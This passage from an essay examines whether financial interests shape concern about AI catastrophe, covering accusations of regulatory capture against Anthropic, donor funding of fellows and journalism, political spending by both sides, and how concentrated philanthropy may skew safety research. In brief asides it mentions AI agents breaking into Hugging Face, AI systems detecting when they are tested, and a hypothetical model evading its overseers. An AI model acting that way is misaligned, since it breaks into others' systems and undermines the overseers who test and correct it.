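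Beliefs that benefit the people who hold them deserve suspicion, and Interconnects, which considers extinction too unlikely to discuss, reports that people at the leading companies, Anthropic especially, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement. But Ball is wrong to say that the industry imposed the story of extinction on the public. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, which Ball himself cites, came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was worrying about superintelligence a decade before that. Some of the companies' founders started them because they already had this fear.

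### Rules that keep rivals out

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of being mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026.

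Regulation has favoured large companies in other industries, because complying with a rule often costs a fixed amount that they can easily pay and small companies can't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and developers of open models would struggle.

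If Anthropic wanted regulatory capture, it would favour rules whose costs fell mainly on smaller companies and resist rules that constrained Anthropic. It would probably also want one weak federal law to replace stricter state laws.

The record mostly contradicts the claim that Anthropic promotes alarm for its own gain. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require companies to be more open about safety, so Sacks is right that it encouraged state regulation. But California's law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares nearly all start-ups. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier. The Decoder reported that Anthropic also argued in June that Congress should override state laws only with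 a federal system at least as strict.

Amodei's proposals have since become more demanding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he asked for compulsory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called this plan regulatory capture too.

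The waiting period would be an odd choice for a company trying to protect its lead, because Anthropic has one of the two strongest public models and would often have to wait first. A competitor three months behind could catch up during a 90-day wait if its own model hadn't yet triggered the rule. Outside testing and certification fit Sacks's theory better, because anyone who wanted to join the leaders later would have to pay for them. Amodei also opposes a general pause, which would hurt Anthropic far more than any of the measures he supports.

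He wants a regulator modelled on the American agency that certifies aircraft, his favourite comparison. Flying is extremely safe, and two companies make nearly all large airliners. Certification isn't the only reason for either fact, but a rule can protect the public and the incumbents at once. Proof that Anthropic would benefit therefore wouldn't show that the rule was unnecessary.

Regulatory capture is most plausible in the case of open models, which anyone can download and run, and which compete with the paid products of OpenAI and Anthropic. Interconnects, which supports open models, predicts severe restrictions if somebody uses one for a deliberate attack like the break-in at Hugging Face. A reader who wanted restrictions replied that people would start using an open model as capable as OpenAI's best almost immediately, with very little to isolate it from other computer systems. Restrictions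 would benefit the large companies, but the reader's reason for wanting them might still be sound.

Another difficulty for Sacks's theory is that the industry isn't united behind regulation. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that leading figures in the industry lobbied against federal action in May 2026. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House team came from the same wealthy technology industry. It asked the same of Anthropic, which expresses fear of AI while raising billions to build it.

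### Whether donors manufactured the public's worry

In November 2025 Sacks shifted his criticism from the companies to the donors, describing a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires whose "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his main evidence, which was that 83 per cent of people surveyed in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

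If money caused the difference, worry should be lower in rich democracies where the donors spend little. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, which gives the same two figures, puts the share at 40 per cent in Canada and 36 per cent in the Netherlands, where these donors have spent far less than in the United States. The comparison is imperfect because Dutch people read American news, but it is enough to undermine an inference drawn only from China and the United States, which differ in much more than philanthropy.

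Public worry about AI also predates most of the funding. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, when the whole field received a few million dollars a year, more than two in five Americans said they were worried that AI could threaten the human race. By January 2023, before either of that year's public statements, the share was just over half. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had already made headlines with their warnings by then, and films had been depicting dangerous AI for half a century.

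If a paid campaign about extinction had shaped public opinion, we would also expect people to worry mainly about extinction. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the risks most people fear are cheating, bias and lost jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". This fits the opposition to data centres, which is largely about electricity bills. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research Sacks cited, still calls the network of safety groups "a top down one", which may well be true of the organisations but doesn't explain the public's opinions.

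Donors may have amplified an existing worry. In May 2025 the Center for AI Safety announced plans for "emotionally resonant video ads", partnerships with influencers and placements in print and other media. Its new spokesman said that everyone needed to know "the brutal truth" about extinction. This is an ordinary advertising campaign, and its organisers describe it openly. Measuring its effect would require polling similar places with and without the advertisements.

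### Fellows and reporters

Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in Politico in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Bordelon that the fellows could steer lawmakers' attention towards distant catastrophes and encourage licensing rules that would help the leading companies.

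Paying for fellows in congressional offices is the most worrying use of the donors' money, because an adviser can affect a bill without the public noticing. Fellowships paid for by outsiders are common in Washington, and many offices have nobody else who understands the technology, so a fellow may improve a law as well as slant it. Finding out whether the fellows changed policy would require comparing offices that took them with similar offices that didn't. Even then, any difference might arise because senators who already feared AI were more likely to ask for a fellow.

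Donors close to the safety movement also pay for journalism. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism will spend that sum by the end of 2027 on coverage of AI, including grants to mainstream newsrooms. The money could influence coverage even if nobody changes what reporters write, because an editor with a grant for AI stories will run more of them. A fair test would compare the number of stories about extinction in outlets with and without grants, and check whether the funded reporters are as hard on safety groups as on AI companies.

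The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the broadest accusation. In *INVESTIGATION*, Wang (2026) alleges that effective altruists used the Hugging Face break-in, the July letter and Coxon's resignation in a premeditated effort to win support for a slowdown. Two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Jay Obernolte introduced an amended bill of his own. Anthropic is near the top of both men's lists of campaign contributors. Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, two nonprofits that Wang traces to effective altruism, helped organise the July letter.

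Some of these links show that people in AI safety know and fund one another, which nobody disputes. Others are very weak. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, and Wang notes that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund. That fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley became a director. The same method could tie the investigation itself to Sacks, who once edited the Stanford Review, and to Peter Thiel, who co-founded it and was also MIRI's lead donor.

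Wang's evidence is consistent with a network that was ready to use bad news when it came. Effective altruists did not cause OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Guidelight and Encode could help circulate a letter, but more than a thousand employees still had to decide to sign it, and many of them risked annoying their employers.

### Money on the sceptics' side

People who play down the danger also have financial backers. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend without limit on elections), launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Shakeel Hashim, its purpose was to spend "obscene amounts of money" to discourage politicians from regulating AI. The group says it supports "a strong and thoughtful national regulatory framework", according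 to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in October that Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores. Bores lost, but the rival who beat him has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group received no new donations in the third quarter. Conway regretted giving, according to a colleague, and Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, which the Tarbell Center publishes, so their satisfaction at these troubles is unsurprising, but most of their figures come from official filings that anyone can check.

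The safety side also spends on elections. Public First, which is funded mostly by Anthropic, gave another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a California legislator who has long campaigned for AI safety laws. Tomorrow Together, a new group, announced $4 million of spending. Leading the Future started with far more, having raised $100 million to stop regulation. Anyone who thinks $10 million for journalism discredits the fear of AI should be at least as suspicious of that money.

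But donations are a poor guide to what a politician will do. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored Lieu's kill-switch bill. Obernolte, one of the two congressmen Wang links to Anthropic, drafted the bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development, and groups worried about catastrophe opposed it.

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, foresaw some of this in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). Baum compared doubts about superintelligence with the doubts that tobacco companies had spread about the link between smoking and cancer. The companies could delay government action by keeping the question open, without having to prove that cigarettes were safe. Baum thought that scepticism about superintelligence was still mostly honest intellectual disagreement, but that companies could easily use it to avoid regulation.

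The comparison with tobacco is unfair to many sceptics. Tobacco companies hid their own research findings, whereas writers such as Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor publish arguments that anyone can examine. Scientists could also measure the harm from smoking by counting deaths, which nobody can do for superintelligence. The risk Baum described comes from people who use the sceptics' arguments without caring whether they are right. Marc Andreessen, who called the fear of AI a cult, co-founded the firm that became one of Leading the Future's main donors, and he would lose money if regulation slowed the companies the firm has invested in.

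### How much a motive should count

Most people can't check a claim about a secret AI system, so they have to decide whom to trust. A motive to exaggerate, like a tendency to expect doom, weakens a person's testimony but doesn't necessarily make it worthless. Suppose a company's researchers would be 90 per cent likely to raise the alarm if the danger were real, and 60 per cent likely if it weren't, because alarm is good for business or normal among their friends. A reader who thought the danger had a 5 per cent chance of being real should raise that to only about 7 per cent after hearing them. An investor's reassurance, discounted in the same way, should lower it from 5 per cent to about 3.4.

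Testimony is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic lacks a plan is more credible than a general warning from Amodei, and a concession from Andreessen that AI might kill people would be more credible than his manifesto. Agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems, since Coxon, Hubinger and Benton all chose to work at a company that attracts people who already share the fear.

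A speaker's motive hardly matters when others can test the claim. Coxon told Axios that AI systems now detect when someone is testing them. Researchers who dislike him can check this themselves, and the result won't depend on who booked his interviews or paid for his scholarship.

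## Whether reliance on a few funders distorts the research

Experiments that would check a claim like Coxon's need funding, which in this field usually comes from one of a few donors. Donors can influence research without telling anyone what to conclude, because their money affects which questions people study, who trains for the work, where the results appear and what researchers risk by disagreeing.

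Most researchers funded by donors who worry about AI catastrophe share that worry. That may be because donors choose people who already agree with them, in which case each researcher can be honest while the field as a whole has blind spots. But if researchers adjust their conclusions to keep their grants, readers can't trust the individual papers either.

### Which questions get money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, allocated $34.33 million in 2025. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million went to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity, leaving under $3 million for all other causes, including forecasting and fertility. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving invited people to found new AI safety organisations, with grants that start at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million. Manifund reports that it automatically filters out proposals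 unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.

When donors with similar views supply most of a field's money, a question that interests none of them may go unstudied. An individual donor can reasonably specialise, and a cancer charity has no obligation to fund research on heart disease.

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, thought this was happening in her own field. In a 2019 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, she asked whether "splashy philanthropy" would make biosecurity focus on the wrong risks. Biological risks include natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, was mainly interested in the few that could cause a global catastrophe, which Lentzos considered among the least likely. She wrote that its large grants to a few groups were absorbing much of the field's experienced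 staff. She also objected that a private foundation was gaining influence over international policy faster than anyone could study the effects.

Lentzos named few concrete losses. A reader of her article who talked to biosecurity researchers got the impression that some had changed subject, and that people welcomed a major new funder but were wary of the sudden change in what they could get money for. This evidence is second-hand, but it supports her main claim. The foundation's defenders could reply that an unlikely disaster deserves attention if it would be bad enough, and that governments also steer research, often with the next election in mind.

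AI safety hardly existed as a field before these donors funded it, so they had little established research to displace. But this also means there is no older, independently funded field to compare their priorities with.

Funding from AI companies also has a slant. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, chose a later group of grantees for its $10 million safety fund from more than 100 proposals. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes projects on cyberattacks, industrial control systems and AI agents that could help to cause large-scale harm. These subjects are worthwhile, but they mostly concern what other people might do with the companies' products, not whether the companies should be building them.

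### Who trains and gets hired

One foundation can now fund every step of a student's path into AI safety. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for student groups at universities around the world. BlueDot Impact, which Coefficient supports, teaches courses in AI safety and had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, most of them small. In September Coefficient also transferred its programme for career changers to BlueDot. Many of the organisations that hire these people also depend on Coefficient.

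A funded career path can lose sceptics even if nobody turns them away and the money changes nobody's mind. Suppose that equal numbers of students who accept the case for catastrophe and students who doubt it enter a path with four stages: a student group, a course, a grant and a job. If 60 per cent of believers but only 40 per cent of doubters continue at each stage, believers will outnumber doubters by about five to one at the end.

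Some grantmakers come from the field they fund. Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI before he joined Open Philanthropy, where he led grantmaking on AI governance and policy. He has written that he has personally believed since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, although he is more agnostic when he considers other people's opinions. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), its twelve evaluators that year included two of MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, as well as Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who wants more attention for gradual harms. Three of the twelve chose to remain anonymous.

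*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines the field's epistemic culture, meaning the habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. It argues that web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions each strengthen the others. For example, a forecast of early superintelligence can persuade a student to change career, and a prize can then bring that student's work to a funder's notice. The study describes a close community convincingly, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show how much members' beliefs would differ if the money had come from someone else.

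The survey by Grace and colleagues is the nearest thing to a comparison group, since most AI researchers never went through the donor-funded programmes. Their median estimate of the risk was 5 per cent, which suggests that donors didn't create the concern. The median was 25 per cent among people at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, and the way the field recruits could have influenced that figure much more.

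### Where the work appears

Much of the field's research first appears on web forums or as preprints, before any journal has reviewed it. Anyone can criticise it there, often within hours, but most of the critics belong to the same community. The forums also aren't entirely separate from the funders. Lightcone Commons, a platform through which donors choose grants together, belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs LessWrong, one of the field's main forums. Oliver Habryka, who launched the platform, is one of its evaluators. There is no evidence that anyone has misused this arrangement, but an author may need an audience and a grant from the same organisation.

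Journals are an obvious alternative, and *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews what they publish. Some web pages wrongly credit the review to Milton Mueller. In September 2024 the team searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic work, and found 233 records, or 188 after removing duplicates. They cut these to 110 after reading the abstracts, and to 81 after at least two of the three reviewers had read each paper in full.

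Bareis and colleagues found many "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", although they had expected these databases' standards to guarantee careful arguments. Authors often compared machines with people, assumed that consciousness would emerge from more computing, or went from discussing ordinary AI to discussing a general intelligence they hadn't defined. Calculations of the date or probability of disaster were very common. Hardly any papers considered the chips, electricity, investment and politics that AI depends on. The reviewers named Thorstad as one of the few exceptions.

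Bareis and colleagues make a good point about missing material conditions, since shortages of chips or power could delay an intelligence explosion. Their complaint about numbers is weaker. They think probabilities give writers an undeserved air of authority, but Carlsmith, for one, used them to show exactly where a reader might disagree. They also say that ties between Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped move the extinction agenda to the centre of American policymaking, but Andreessen is one of the agenda's fiercest opponents.

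The review deliberately leaves out the forum posts and preprints where much of the field publishes, so it provides little evidence about the quality of the best work. It also provides no evidence about the effect of donors, because Bareis and colleagues didn't ask who had paid for each paper. Their own funding came from the German research ministry. The review does suggest that moving the field's work into journals wouldn't, by itself, make the arguments much better.

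### What criticism costs

The most detailed account of pressure on critics comes from two researchers inside the field, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argues that the study of existential risk lacks a rigorous method. Cremer and Kemp called its dominant approach "techno-utopian" because it defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential, and pictures that potential as a future of advanced technology and enormous populations. People who want different futures can therefore disagree about which dangers are existential, even if they agree about the chance of extinction.

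Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction and collapse separately from the question of what would make the future valuable. They also complained that the field had adopted some influential ideas with almost no peer-reviewed research behind them. One was differential technological development, the proposal to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. They added that a small, unrepresentative group shouldn't decide which risks humanity accepts, since those risks affect everybody.

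The published text was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed it. Cremer and Kemp wrote that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Senior scholars had told them privately that criticising leading effective altruists could make it impossible to get money from the movement's funders, and some had tried to stop publication. Others privately thanked Cremer and Kemp for saying what they didn't dare to say themselves. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified.

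Some reviewers had replied that the field was already diverse and open to criticism, or that no "techno-utopian approach" existed. After publication, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said it pained him that the critics had needed to worry about money, and offered to fund or otherwise encourage thorough criticism of the movement's ideas. The offer was generous, but it let the people being criticised choose which criticism to fund.

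In late 2024 Muehlhauser responded to broader complaints about Open Philanthropy's choices. He said it had limited money, staff and knowledge and turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, so people couldn't infer its reasons from a refusal. He did confirm that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, had indicated that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He said that other donors would pay for such work and that good proposals were scarcer than money.

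A critic in the same discussion replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95 per cent of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced, a figure Muehlhauser disputed. If one donor does supply nearly all the money, a subject the donor avoids will attract few proposals, because people don't found organisations they expect nobody to fund. The critic accepted that Open Philanthropy was willing to work with people who attacked it, but thought attacking Moskovitz or Good Ventures was riskier.

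Funders have paid for sceptical research. Open Philanthropy was a major supporter of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, where Thorstad worked for several years and wrote early versions of his papers disputing the intelligence explosion and the astronomical value of reducing risk. Thorstad has also worked as a consultant for the foundation and won prizes for his posts on the movement's forum. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the forecasting tournament in which superforecasters thought extinction very unlikely. In 2023 it offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI, and most of the winning essays argued for less alarm, including Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*.

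This is strong evidence against the idea that donors pay only for frightening conclusions. Some people who fear extinction even make the opposite complaint, that Open Philanthropy was reluctant to support anyone trying to stop the AI companies. But Thorstad and Bates disagreed with the funders about the size of a risk or the value of reducing it, whereas Cremer and Kemp disputed the donors' right to decide so much and proposed breaking up the large funding bodies. Donors could welcome disagreement about their estimates and still dislike a challenge to their power.

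A funder's record of grants also can't show how many critical papers people decided not to write. If researchers believe criticism is dangerous to them, they will keep quiet even if the funder would never have punished them.

### A disputed grant round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method of choosing grants partly protects unpopular projects. Each evaluator estimates how much good each applicant would do with the next dollar, and the evaluators then take turns assigning money to their best remaining option. One enthusiastic evaluator can therefore direct money to a project that doesn't interest the others.

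This process came under strain in 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13 million in its main round, more than double the upper estimate of $28 million. The fund had expected its general track to be the largest, at $10 million to $20 million. Instead, it recommended nearly half the money, $31.22 million, through the Freedom Track, where it had expected $2 million to $4 million.

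The evaluators had very little time. One of them reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that more than 200 applications remained after a first filter, and that the fund expected each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on them, which is less than nine minutes an application. This evaluator spent longer, sometimes several times longer, and still felt "starved for time". People in that position will tend to rely on what they already know about the applicants, which favours those with friends in the field.

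The dispute was about who made the final decision on grants. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, can refuse to pass on a grant if it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. It asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposals. Early messages to the evaluators described this panel as voting on grants and able to veto them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls that a miscommunication, for which the company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, takes responsibility, and says the panel's opinions were never binding. Ashkie acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that the company had declined to pass on some grants the evaluators had recommended.

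The company says it doesn't want to work with people who spread calls for violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. Any responsible donor would refuse to pay for calls to violence. The second standard is much vaguer, and somebody could use it against a harsh but fair critic.

A more serious weakness is that the company drew the panel's members from groups it had worked with or recommended for funding. It particularly valued the views of those active in the same area as a proposal, so members may have been judging competitors. Four members, including the Center for AI Safety, have agreed to be named, and five have not. The company's staff and the donors see each member's opinions, but the applicants and the evaluators do not. Academic reviewers are usually anonymous too, but they don't normally depend for money on the person who reads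 their reviews.

On 3 October the fund publicly withdrew a recommended grant to the researcher John Wentworth because it found public statements of his objectionable and contrary to its values. The case shows that a researcher in this field can lose a grant over public statements. It isn't evidence that the fund punishes criticism of itself, because Manifund doesn't describe the statements in its account.

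### How medicine measures a sponsor's influence

Medical researchers have measured how much a sponsor affects results. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other backers. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 studies with other backers reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

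The usual quality checks didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of them, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But sponsors can influence a result in ways that these checks miss. A well-conducted study can mislead if the sponsor chose the question to get a particular answer, for example by comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one. Sponsors can also leave disappointing trials unpublished.

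Researchers could make the same comparison for AI risk by sorting papers by funder, asking readers who didn't know the funder to judge how dangerous each paper makes AI sound, and comparing the groups. They would need about 130 papers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 50 and 67 per cent. The 81 papers in the review by Bareis and colleagues would be too few, even if somebody looked up their funders.

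They would also have to look for bias in more than one direction. A drug company wants its drug to succeed, but a donor who fears AI and owns shares in Anthropic might prefer research that is alarming about AI in general but favourable to Anthropic.

Even a clear difference wouldn't show whether money had changed researchers' conclusions or donors had chosen people who already held them. A better test would follow applicants who narrowly won a grant and others who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar at the start, so if the winners expressed more alarm in their later work than the losers did, the grant would be the likely reason. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators put a value on each application, so the fund already has much of the information such a study would need.

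### Other places to do the research

Research on AI risk also goes on inside AI companies, universities and government bodies, each of which depends on somebody.

| | Independence | Access to unreleased AI | Expertise | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic institutes | Free of company management, but reliant on a few donors | Only if companies allow it | Deep on AI risk, narrower elsewhere | Lasts while donors stay rich and interested |
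| Company teams | Weakest, since the employer can overrule them | Best | Strongest on the newest systems | Lasts while managers want it |
| Universities | Tenure protects some staff, but grants still steer topics | Usually poor | Widest range of subjects | The university lasts, but an institute may not |
| State bodies | Free of donors' control, but not of ministers' | Mostly by agreement with companies | Good, if they can compete with company salaries | Lasts until policy changes |

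A company team can disappear quickly, as one did at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both leaders had resigned.

A university can protect researchers from a donor who dislikes their findings, but it can also shut down their work for its own reasons. The Future of Humanity Institute had willing donors, but they couldn't save it after its parent faculty froze hiring and fundraising. Public grants can support university researchers for longer than most donors will. The University of York has £8.05 million from a British research council to train doctoral students in safe AI from 2024 to 2032, though that is less than £1 million a year.

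The UK AI Security Institute comes closest to combining access to AI models with independence from donors, because the government pays for it and leading companies have let it test models before release. It is still subject to politics. In February 2025 ministers changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, two present harms that critics of extinction talk care about. Its Alignment Project also takes money from AI companies and philanthropic funds such as Schmidt Sciences, so it isn't a fully separate source of research money.

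Donors' money may be the least stable funding. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported a 10 per cent estimate from Anthropic's Claude but would have guessed higher. Such a crash could reduce giving by Tallinn, Moskovitz and employees of AI companies at the same time. Another respondent suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding would also be less valuable if AI had stalled.

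Every institution depends on someone, so a finding deserves most trust when institutions that depend on different people reach it separately. If a government body, a university group and METR all found that a model evaded its overseers, a donor's or minister's preferences would not easily explain the result. Their agreement is weaker evidence the more they share backers and staff.

### Possible remedies

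The cheapest remedy is disclosure: funders could publish their evaluators' conflicts of interest and, with applicants' permission, their reasons for refusing grants. But disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure works best when readers can get a second opinion from someone with a different interest.

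Public money could pay for that second opinion. AI Forge, a programme of the US National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA, pays universities to study how to understand and control AI systems. Its latest awards are worth about $1.5 million each over one year. Such grants reduce reliance on donors, though a military agency also has interests that could influence the research.

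Public money can also end up following private priorities. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects to a $17.25 million NSF grant to the Laude Institute, which the venture capitalist Andy Konwinski launched and which also receives money from the technology industry. A committee gives eight teams $250,000 each, and after six months they compete for $10 million. Bak-Coleman thinks the permitted topics, which include retraining workers, favour the industry. The suspicion is reasonable because Konwinski co-founded the AI company Perplexity, but one programme can't show how often this happens. A public agency could avoid the problem by choosing the topics itself.

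Adding donors reduces the distortion only if the new donors take different advice. Lightcone Commons lets several donors share the cost of grants and choose whose judgement to follow, and it expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Its fifteen evaluators include Yudkowsky, Soares and Habryka, so new donors who rely on them will probably make many of the same choices as existing donors. The evaluators share a fee of up to 2 per cent of the money they direct, which could come to $900,000 for the round and gives them a reason to recommend what donors already like. Donors can bring their own evaluators, and choosing some from outside the field would add more variety.

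A funder can also let people with different priorities allocate part of its budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track, on which Kasirzadeh served in 2025, recommended $8.02 million in 2026, about 13 per cent of the main round. This does more for diversity than a prize for criticism, because it lets people outside the usual circle decide what to fund.

Joint studies by opponents deal most directly with biased questions, because both sides must agree on the method and on what each result would mean before they see it. Rosenberg and colleagues' project did this well, except that Open Philanthropy both paid for it and helped recommend the experts who were concerned about AI risk. A fairer version would let each side choose its own members and have a donor and a public body share the cost. A good subject would be the comparison of applicants who narrowly won grants with those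 who narrowly missed them. Critics such as Cremer and Kemp would agree beforehand with the grantmakers on how large a difference would count as distortion.
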